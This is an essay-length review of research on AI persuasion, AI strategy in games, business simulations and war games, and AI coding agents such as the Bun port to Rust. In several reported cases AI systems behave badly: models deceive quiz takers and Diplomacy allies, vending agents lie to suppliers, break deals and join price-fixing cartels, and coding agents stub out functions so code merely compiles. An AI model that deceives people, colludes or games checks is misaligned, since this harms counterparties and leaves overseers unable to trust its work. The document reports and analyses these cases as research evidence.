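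Larger models and personalisation make AI slightly more persuasive. The 2025 study estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would gain about 1.6 points, and one with a hundred times as much about 3.2. Giving the AI personal information, such as the participant's earlier opinion or political party, added 0.4 points. Training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The study estimated that combining the best choices of every kind would give a maximum of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. This maximum applies to the models and methods of early 2025, and better training could raise it. Even so, AI's lead over the best human persuaders looks likely to stay smaller than its lead in chess.

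These participants had all agreed to take part in a paid study. Outside a study like this, most people would stop reading long before the end of 1,900 words about rail fares.

### From opinions to actions

People can change an opinion without doing anything, so experiments that ask them to act test the prediction more directly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models asked a total of 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign a petition, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their real name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the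 organisation behind the petition.

Telling the AI to argue with facts changed opinions most, but it was the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the AI mix all the techniques was the most effective, at 23.7 points. Across the versions tested, those that changed opinions more did not tend to get more signatures. The AI changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but it got signatures mostly from people who already sympathised. If AI is better at getting people to act when they are already willing, it should be harder for it to get people to act against their own interests. The researchers didn't test that, and they didn't compare the AI with human persuaders.

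The last of the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders did compare people and AI on an action. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years, competed against Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

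The researchers did not test a slowed-down AI here, so nobody knows how much of this lead came from speed. The petition results are a reason not to assume the explanation for opinions also applies here. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the £20 test can also be raised against using a donation of 21 pence as evidence about the prediction. AI beat professionals at their own job, but that job is persuading people to do something that most of them approve of.

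### When the person loses out

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz experiment with 888 people, who were paid for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. Most of them had a partner, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human partners earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

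People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62% when a human partner argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did. Since wrong answers cost money, Claude's deception reduced people's earnings by about twice as much as the human partners' did. The quiz takers were trying to answer correctly and, like most fraud victims, did not know they were acting against their interests.

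However, the human partners were ordinary online workers who were not allowed to search the web or use AI. The prediction concerns trained people, so this result can't refute it. Liu and colleagues did not equalise length or time either. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human partners about 14. In an analysis of several message features together, length had a larger estimated effect than Claude's heavier use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely", but only the word use had a statistically reliable link to Claude's lead. Such words can't explain the AI's wins in the debater experiments, where it used fewer of them than the people did.

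Claude's advantage also shrank over time. At first, people followed its advice about 13 points more often than the human partners' advice, but the gap narrowed by about a point with each question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. People who had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments trusted it less afterwards. Such suspicion naturally limits deception, at least when the victim gets several chances to notice. In a second experiment, the model DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often than the human partners had, but it was no better than they were at steering people to correct answers.

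*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested choices with more realistic consequences. It had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some chose between a safe and a risky investment fund, some chose between food supplements, and others considered a public policy. All could then stake a small bonus on their choice. Compared with reading one-sided information cards, talking to Gemini 3 Pro made people significantly more likely to commit money in the investment task, but not in the other two. Telling the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3% in the policy task, with no clear gain in persuasion. Staking a pound on an investment isn't clearly a mistake, and the study had no human persuaders for comparison.

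Akbulut and colleagues also explain that better evidence is scarce because researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to the people they study. The researchers in the experiments above didn't try to get anyone to hand over savings, reveal a password or break a rule at work.

Research on fraud comes closer to such acts, but the samples are small. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails to 101 volunteers. The volunteers clicked on the links in 54% of the emails written by AI and 54% of those written by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic email. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this tie, although a sample this small could hide a sizeable difference. In 2025 Gilad Gressel and colleagues simulated the early stage of a romance scam over a week of text messages. People complied with a harmless request from the AI 46% of the time and from human operators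 18% of the time. That result counts against the prediction, but complying with a harmless request is very different from losing one's savings.

### The state of the prediction

The prediction is still open, but it would already have failed without its condition about self-interest. AI beat elite debaters at changing opinions and professional fundraisers at raising money, by margins that are hard to dismiss as small. The quiz and the romance-scam simulation suggest that AI may also be better at leading people to harm themselves, but the quiz used untrained persuaders, the simulation was small, and the stakes were low in both.

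Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, that skilled persuaders had little room to improve, has weakened more than their prediction. In text conversations, an AI's ability to write at length without delay accounted for about 4 points out of 13. They could reply that a campaign worker with prepared answers would recover most of that, but nobody has tested this.

Evidence from real crimes might settle the question where laboratory experiments can't. If investigators could compare how much money victims lose per conversation in AI-run and human-run scams, they would be measuring almost exactly what the prediction describes. Equal losses per conversation would still be bad for the public, because a criminal group can run thousands of AI conversations at once without recruiting anyone.

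The results for the slowed-down AI suggest that people who supervise AI systems could take the easy precaution of limiting how much a system can write to the person who approves its requests. The limit would have to be strict, because even at 55 words per reply, the AI moved opinions about as far as the coached debaters did.

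## Strategy in negotiation, business and war games

A chief executive who buys a rival company may wait ten years to learn whether the purchase was a good idea. Such delays are one reason to doubt that better or faster thinking helps much with strategy. The fullest version of this argument predates Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In 2022, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists then at Harvard, argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that better information processing adds little to long-range planning.

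### The argument against "3-dimensional chess"

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields. They distinguish work by how soon anyone can judge the result. Designing a bridge or writing a piece of software has a short-term goal, because an expert can evaluate the result on its own merits. Nobody can assess a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has tried it, so that goal is long-term. They ask whether an AI with long-term goals would defeat people assisted by short-term AI, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with tool-augmented humans.

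Barak and Edelman think it would not, mainly because the distant future is noisy. An elaborate weather model easily beats a simple rule over a few days, but its advantage disappears further ahead. They expect the same of economies and politics, where many people who are hard to predict react to one another. Suppose a plan works only if 20 steps in a row go as foreseen, and each has a 95% chance. The plan then succeeds 36% of the time. Raising the chance at each step to 99% would increase that to 82%, but better planning can't do this if the remaining 5% is pure luck. The argument depends on how much of the uncertainty is luck rather than ignorance.

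Long-range strategy is also hard to learn by trial and error because real decisions cannot be replayed. AlphaZero could return to a chess position and try another move, but a company cannot rerun a merger. If each step carries a 1% risk of a dead end, about 37% of 100-step attempts produce a useful result, but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts do. Barak and Edelman therefore expected powerful AI to come from training on short tasks. Developers have since made heavy use of trial and error to train language models, mostly on mathematics and programming, where software can score the answers. Their prediction has proved fairly accurate, although the tasks have become much longer.

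Finally, a strategist needs authority. Barak and Edelman contrast an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and people can check whether market share rises. The chief executive would follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would follow such a strategy blindly. One could add that strategists depend on information that other people hold, such as the lowest price a rival would accept, which calculation often can't reveal.

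An AI could get around the need for authority by working through a human figurehead. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulation, since even a clever person struggles to talk a dog out of a bone. The later experiments with elite debaters are evidence against that view.

They also cite data that the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and his colleagues took from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But in the same data, the heads of large companies scored higher than the heads of small ones, which suggests that ability matters somewhat. Experience, connections and luck could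 hide the rest of its effect. The data also cover only differences between people, which may be tiny compared with the difference between a person and a future machine.

### Small advantages and rehearsed plans

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* counters that although any single decision may depend mostly on luck, luck tends to cancel out over many decisions, while skill keeps helping. In the essay's example, a chess program that wins 94% of its games against the world's best player would win about 99.8% of best-of-five matches.

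Much smaller advantages also add up over many decisions. Suppose two rivals face a series of equally important decisions, and one of them has a 55% chance of getting the better of each. That rival has a 59% chance of winning the majority of 5 decisions, an 84% chance with 101 decisions, and a 99.9% chance with 1,001. A retailer that sets thousands of prices would benefit greatly from such an advantage, but a government that decides once in a generation whether to go to war would hardly benefit at all. The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. If they all rest on the same mistaken belief about customers, making more of them does not cancel the error.

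Compounding is thus a good answer to Barak and Edelman only where strategy consists of many small choices rather than a few large ones. Branwen's essay has another answer for chaotic situations, a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." For example, a company that can't predict whether its customers will stay can offer them a discount for signing a three-year contract. This avoids the forecasting problem, but it takes money or bargaining power, which fast thinking does not automatically provide.

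Speed could help more directly by letting a planner try out strategies before acting. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with five minutes of computing time left to evaluate 1,000 alternative strategies. Patel is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such companies will work.

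The value of rehearsal depends on how closely the simulation matches reality. Suppose the quality of plans follows a bell curve, and simulated scores have a correlation of r with real results. If a planner picks the plan with the best simulated score out of n, its expected real quality is

r × m(n)

standard deviations above the average plan. Here m(n) is the expected highest of n random draws from the curve, about 1.54 for 10 plans and 3.24 for 1,000. With a perfect simulator, going from 10 plans to 1,000 roughly doubles the gain. With r = 0.5, the best-looking of 1,000 plans is worth 1.62, barely more than a person with perfect judgement would get from comparing 10. With r = 0.1, it is worth only 0.32.

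Even a bad simulator helps a little under these assumptions. In practice it can do harm, since a wide search tends to find plans that look good only because of the simulator's mistakes. Patel accepts part of this, writing that a company's internal planning needs correction from profits and losses, which are slower but unbiased. A fast planner can therefore run more rehearsals between corrections, but how soon it learns that the simulator was wrong depends on the market.

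### Negotiation in Diplomacy

Almost every measured AI success at strategy comes from a setting with a score, where defenders of the normal-technology view already expect machines to do well. The board game Diplomacy is one of the harder cases, because players also have to deal with people. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Hardly anyone can win without allies, and nothing forces players to keep their promises.

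In November 2022, the same month as Barak and Edelman's essay, Meta announced Cicero, an AI that played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiating with human players. Its planning module predicted every player's moves from the board and the messages so far, then looked for good moves in response. The module had trained by playing against itself, but Meta kept its play close to human habits because a program trained only that way can develop conventions that human allies don't understand. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 online games wrote messages to fit the chosen moves. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

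Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Each negotiation round lasted five minutes, so players had a final score within hours. Short rounds may favour a machine that can write to six people at once, and Meta's results don't separate this advantage from better planning.

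A later study suggests that Cicero's success depended more on planning than on conversation. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games of Diplomacy between people and Cicero. Cicero consistently outplayed them, but the researchers found that its deception and persuasion were limited. Meta had also built a program called Diplodocus for a version without messages, and it did better than almost all the people in a 200-game tournament.

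In 2025 Alex Duffy and colleagues released software that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy without special training. In early games between models, OpenAI's o3 often won by deceiving its allies. These games show that a general-purpose model can now follow a long negotiation, but not that it negotiates better than a skilled person, because the models mostly played one another.

Software can simulate Diplomacy's rules perfectly, and records of past games gave Cicero a rough model of how people behave. Cicero's planner needed a fixed list of legal moves and an agreed score, which real negotiations lack. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how AI would perform in trade negotiations, where even negotiators on the same side may disagree about what counts as winning.

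### Simulated shops and real ones

Business is a better test of whether skill carries over, because the company Andon Labs has tried AI agents in both simulated and real shops. In its Vending-Bench test, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock by email and setting prices. In the original 2025 version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the test finished with $844. The model's results varied widely between runs, and some ended in collapse. In one, the model misunderstood a delivery, decided that the business had closed, and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

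Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later, harder version. The simulation covers a year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026.

In July 2026, Andon Labs reported a competitive version of the vending test, in which three models ran rival machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with scores from the solo test, because competitors affect prices and sales.

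Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000 a year in the solo test. It calculated that figure from daily profits rather than by having a person play, so the estimate could be too high. If it is roughly right, the best models earn far less than they could in a task with a clear score and quick feedback. It isn't obvious that more speed would close the gap, since the test runs on a simulated clock and models don't have to keep up with events in real time. According to Andon Labs, the models lack some of the analytical skills that a top score requires.

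The winning methods also suggest why success in a simulation may not carry over to real business. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Retail Systems reported in *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. The news tracker Distill Intelligence says that Claude Fable 5 joined price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still underperformed. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, and a supplier who catches a customer lying may stop delivering. These consequences can take years to arrive, so a simulation that lasts one year and scores only money cannot include most of them.

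In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It found suppliers and handled requests, but employees talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes below cost, and it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The business's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes the loss to mistakes and exploitable discounts that compounded.

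An earlier Claude model had beaten the human score in the simulator, so success there did not carry over reliably. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed. But the simulated customers in the first Vending-Bench only chose whether to buy, while the real ones bargained, joked and looked for weaknesses. Feedback took only days, but the simulator had left out dealing with customers like these, which was the hardest part of the job.

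The shop's finances improved in a second phase, and by the end of 2025 it had mostly stopped losing money. IntuitionLabs points out that a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each one helped. Anthropic considered it important to make the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Human businesses rely on such procedures too. Even then, Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded a version of the agent in their office to give away its stock, and it lost more than $1,000.

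Andon Labs has since put agents called Luna and Mona in charge of real shops. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on one event in exchange for publicity. Sales don't show whether a business makes a profit, and the publicity may or may not pay off, so anyone judging Mona's strategy has to wait for the results, as they would with a human manager.

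Tests of larger decisions have had mixed results. In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues compared GPT-4o with 344 people, each running a simulated car company. GPT-4o did better on most measures, but the virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students, because GPT-4o coped badly with sudden shocks such as a pandemic. Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested a GPT-4 adviser in a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The adviser had no measurable effect on average. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained roughly 15 to 20%, while those who had been struggling did about 10% worse. Both studies used models that are now old, but the Kenyan one is unusually valuable because it measured real revenue and profits.

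### War games

Feedback is slowest in war, and nobody wants to fight more wars to get it, so military planners use war games. Teams represent opposing sides, and an umpire or a set of rules decides what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute leaves out military AI, so war-game studies do not test its predictions.

Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on much, but the models were sometimes more aggressive, and choices varied with the model and its instructions. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the players agreed with one another far too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The study measured how closely the models resembled the experts, not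 whose decisions were better, because a fictional crisis has no known right decision.

In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three recent AI models play simulated nuclear crises against each other. The models reasoned at length about bluffing and reputation, and at least one side used a nuclear weapon in about 95% of the 21 games. This finding may not carry over to real crises. The games had no human players for comparison, and a model may treat nuclear war differently when it is obviously fictional.

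Speed has a clearer benefit in short-term military planning. In US Air Force tests in 2025, software suggested responses to a simulated air battle in seconds, while human crews took about 15 minutes. The general who presented early results warned that not all of the software's plans were workable. Officers can check within minutes whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach its target, but they have no comparable way to check whether striking the target will shorten the war.

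## Software written by AI agents

A programmer can find out within minutes whether a program passes its tests, but may need months to find out whether anyone wants it. Software work therefore combines quick feedback, as in chess, with slow feedback, as in strategy. AI agents now write much of the new code at many companies, so software is a good place to see how much their speed on tasks with quick feedback speeds up the whole job.

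### How agents ported Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that AI agents had translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so the success also advertises his employer's product.

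In Zig, programmers have to release each piece of memory exactly once, when the program has finished with it. Bun's developers sometimes forgot or did it twice, which regularly caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable program, rejects many mistakes of this kind. But Sumner thought translating Bun into Rust by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they could not fix bugs or add features, and he says his team would never have done it.

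The old program served as the specification. The agents had to produce a close, almost mechanical translation with the same structure, so they could consult the old code whenever it was unclear what the new code should do. The main means of verifying the new code was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged on the Rust version. On one Linux system, the suite contained about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million separate checks.

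Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. Other agents made a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448. They worked in about 50 automated workflows, most of them loops in which one agent did a task, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

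In the first attempts, the agents were overwriting one another's unsaved work within two minutes, so Sumner forbade the commands responsible. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and they stopped appearing a few hours later. In both cases he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself.

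According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated the code in about two days and spent about 12 hours on compiler errors. Getting the tests to pass took longer. In the first full run, 972 test files had failures, and two days later 23 still did. The whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor on 14 May, and Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun.

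If his estimate of a year is right, the port went about 33 times faster than it would have by hand, with one engineer instead of three. Much of that speedup came from running many agents at once, which worked well because they could translate most files separately. At the peak, 64 agents together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 lines each, although some of them were reviewing at the time. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

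Sumner chose the project and the method, watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, read their output for signs of trouble, and compared a lot of the new code with the old. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running. But he could not have read all the new code. The port added just over a million lines, and reading one line a second without sleep would have taken 280 hours, longer than the project lasted.

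### What the tests missed

By July, Bun's team had found and fixed 19 regressions, which are things the old version did correctly and the new one did not. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One line of the Zig version added a file to a list while checking a condition. Rust runs checks of that kind only in the debugging version, so in the finished program the file never reached the list, and a feature that updates web pages during development broke for some users. In another case, an agent had filled in a temporary limit and nobody replaced it, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects have.

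These faults got past both the tests and the AI reviewers. Nineteen is a small number for a million lines, but it includes only the faults people had noticed in the first two months. About 4% of the Rust code is also in blocks marked "unsafe", which allow operations that the compiler can't check for memory errors. Many of these blocks exist because Bun relies on libraries in other languages, and the team expects to remove some of the rest by hand or with more agents.

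The port of Bun from Zig to Rust achieved its purpose. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times in a row, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes, after the team did further work on leaks that it had considered too risky to attempt in Zig. Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. On 19 July, however, he found that Bun still offered the port only as a test version.

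This is strong evidence that agents can do a year's work in days when a specification and a verifier already exist. Bun's developers had been building both since 2021.

### An operating system for $916

In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built a working operating system from scratch. According to the company's figures, repeated in MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026), 93 agents made 15,314 calls to the model Gemini 3.5 Flash over 12 hours, at a cost of $916.92. The Bun port cost 180 times as much.

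The goal was much less specific than Bun's. A "working operating system" can be anything from a student exercise to a rival to Windows, and there was no earlier version to compare the result with. That month, a group led from Princeton University, which included Narayanan and Kapoor, examined Google's claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* Google had said that the agents worked from a single prompt, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out that, by Google's own account, it ran to "many thousands of lines". Google did not say how many attempts it took to write the prompt, so people may have done much of the specification work before the 12 hours began.

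The Princeton-led group raises a similar doubt about supervision. Google said the final run needed no human guidance or correction, but did not define what would have counted as either. The agents had apparently cheated in an earlier run, and the team then added safeguards and started again. Google also did not check whether the agents had copied existing code. Simple operating systems are a common university assignment, so many examples are online, and a model could reproduce much of one from memory.

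Rabanser and colleagues could not settle any of this because Google did not release the prompt, code or logs. They credit the company for publishing the cost, and still think the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. A reader commented under the post that this conclusion doesn't follow if Google published too little to judge the claim. That seems right, at least in this case. The agents may have built something impressive, but outsiders can't tell how good it is or how much of it the agents built without human help, whereas anyone can download Bun and run its tests.

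### From lines of code to releases

Single projects give little evidence of how much faster ordinary software teams have become. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many developers from the same year might have been using AI in private.

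The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer works with them, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. Developers save their work in commits, which are small bundles of related changes. A pull request proposes changes for others to review and merge, and a release is a numbered version for people to use. The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tool.

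| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

A summary of these results by MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, reports a rise of up to 180% in coding activity, measured in commits, and 30% more releases. Both figures cover all three generations of tools. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) pairs the same 30% with an eight-fold rise in lines of code. But the eight-fold rise is for interactive agents alone, which raised releases by only 20%. With all the tools, lines of code rose 17-fold. This mismatch makes the gap between growth in code and growth in releases look smaller than the study found, which slightly weakens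 Narayanan and Kapoor's own case.

Lines of code exaggerate the gain because agents tend to write longer code for the same job. Commits are less affected. The release figure covers only developers who had published releases shortly before adopting AI, and the study leaves out most software that companies write for internal use. It has no separate release estimate for autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. The data end in December 2025. Commits by early users of Claude Code rose sharply when a stronger model, Opus 4.5, arrived in November 2025, so later tools may have increased releases more too.

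Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose from mid-2025 across four large app marketplaces, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the additional apps were poor or customers had not found them yet, and the data can't show which.

### A company that set out to double its output

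In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

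Some of that increase would probably have happened without AI. The researchers got a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times when they compared each developer's output before and after adoption, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. The gain was about 12% when developers started using AI and grew over the following months. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

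The engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the number of new features rose along with the total. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But a count of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the changes, and a company with enthusiastic management and no limit on AI spending probably gained more than most.

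These results differ from those of the best-known earlier experiment. Between February and June 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to save them time. This finding holds for those tools and developers, and it is consistent with the small gain that He and colleagues found in old repositories.

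METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, since the tasks where AI helps most were the most likely to be missing. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 12% gain on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, compared with 6% overall. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that AI probably helped more by early 2026 than a year before, though the evidence for the size of the increase is very weak.

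### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap between code and finished software with a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Developers decide what to build, execute the plan by designing and writing the code, and deliver the result, which includes testing, maintenance and answering for failures. They constantly move back and forth between these activities. According to *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, AI has reduced the execution work to almost nothing and left the other two layers largely unchanged. Deciding and delivering also depend on people understanding the code, the business and its surroundings, which takes time.

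The essay draws on *No Silver Bullet*, written some 40 years ago by the computer scientist Fred Brooks. Brooks divided the difficulty of software into an accidental part, such as clumsy programming languages, and an essential part, which is working out exactly what the software should do. Better tools remove only the accidental part, so he expected neither AI nor anything else to make programmers ten times as productive.

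The bottleneck formula gives a rough test of the sandwich model. A 2019 review of studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If coding became instant and nothing else changed, output would rise to 1 / (1 − coding share) times its old level, or between 1.1 and 2.6 times. The 30% rise in releases would fit a coding share of about 23%. If coding became only five times faster, the share would have to be about 29% for the same rise. The results from the company with the doubling target imply a share of 32% for the cautious estimate and 52% for the raw one.

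All of these shares fall within the range, so they fit the model. But the range is so wide that almost any result published so far would fit. Only if finished output rose to more than 2.6 times its earlier level would it show that something besides coding had sped up.

The Bun port is such a result. A 33-fold gain is possible only if at least 97% of the work got faster. Defenders of the sandwich model can fairly reply that Bun's developers had made nearly all of the decisions years before, and that the old code had already settled Brooks's essential difficulty. They have a harder time explaining delivery, because the agents spent more of the 11 days testing and repairing the program than writing it, and testing belongs to the layer that is supposed to resist automation. Agents can apparently take over much of the delivery too when a good verifier exists.

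The results from GitHub support the same conclusion. Demirer and colleagues fitted a model of software production to the autocomplete data, assuming that autocomplete speeds up only the writing of code. In that model, extra code is of little use without extra human effort at the next stage. When they used the model to predict the effect of interactive agents, it greatly underestimated the number of commits and pull requests, which suggests that agents also do some of the work that comes after writing code. The researchers expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages.

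### Who checks the code

Code review is the clearest example of a step that people have begun to hand over to AI. Traditionally, another developer reads each change before it is merged. At the company studied by He and colleagues, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes by the same author.

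The company coped mainly by using software for more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved about half without comment.

It isn't clear that quality suffered. Developers undid no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures cover only the first weeks after a change, so they would miss code that works today but is very hard to modify next year. The researchers say they can rule out little more than a sudden collapse in quality.

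Other data suggest that human review declines most where people rely on agents most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public code repositories, most of them run by AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a small number of heavy users. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate was already only around 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which looked at open-source projects more generally, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review, and that changes from people with little responsibility for the code got through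 faster than those from core members.

There is less evidence about how long agents can work unsupervised. The Bun agents ran for 11 days and made 306 commits between 2 and 3 a.m. one night, far more than a person could have checked in that time. But their supervisor read output and adjusted the workflows for most of the project. Google's 12-hour run supposedly needed no help, but nobody outside the company can confirm this. Neither case shows agents choosing a worthwhile project and completing it unsupervised.

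*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* cites SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions in which developers kept only 44% of the code that agents produced. Agent code that people accepted without review introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of human-written code. The developers had volunteered to share their sessions, so they may not be typical. Still, if developers discard more than half of an agent's code, a person or a program has to decide what to keep, and the time that takes reduces the benefit of writing the code quickly.

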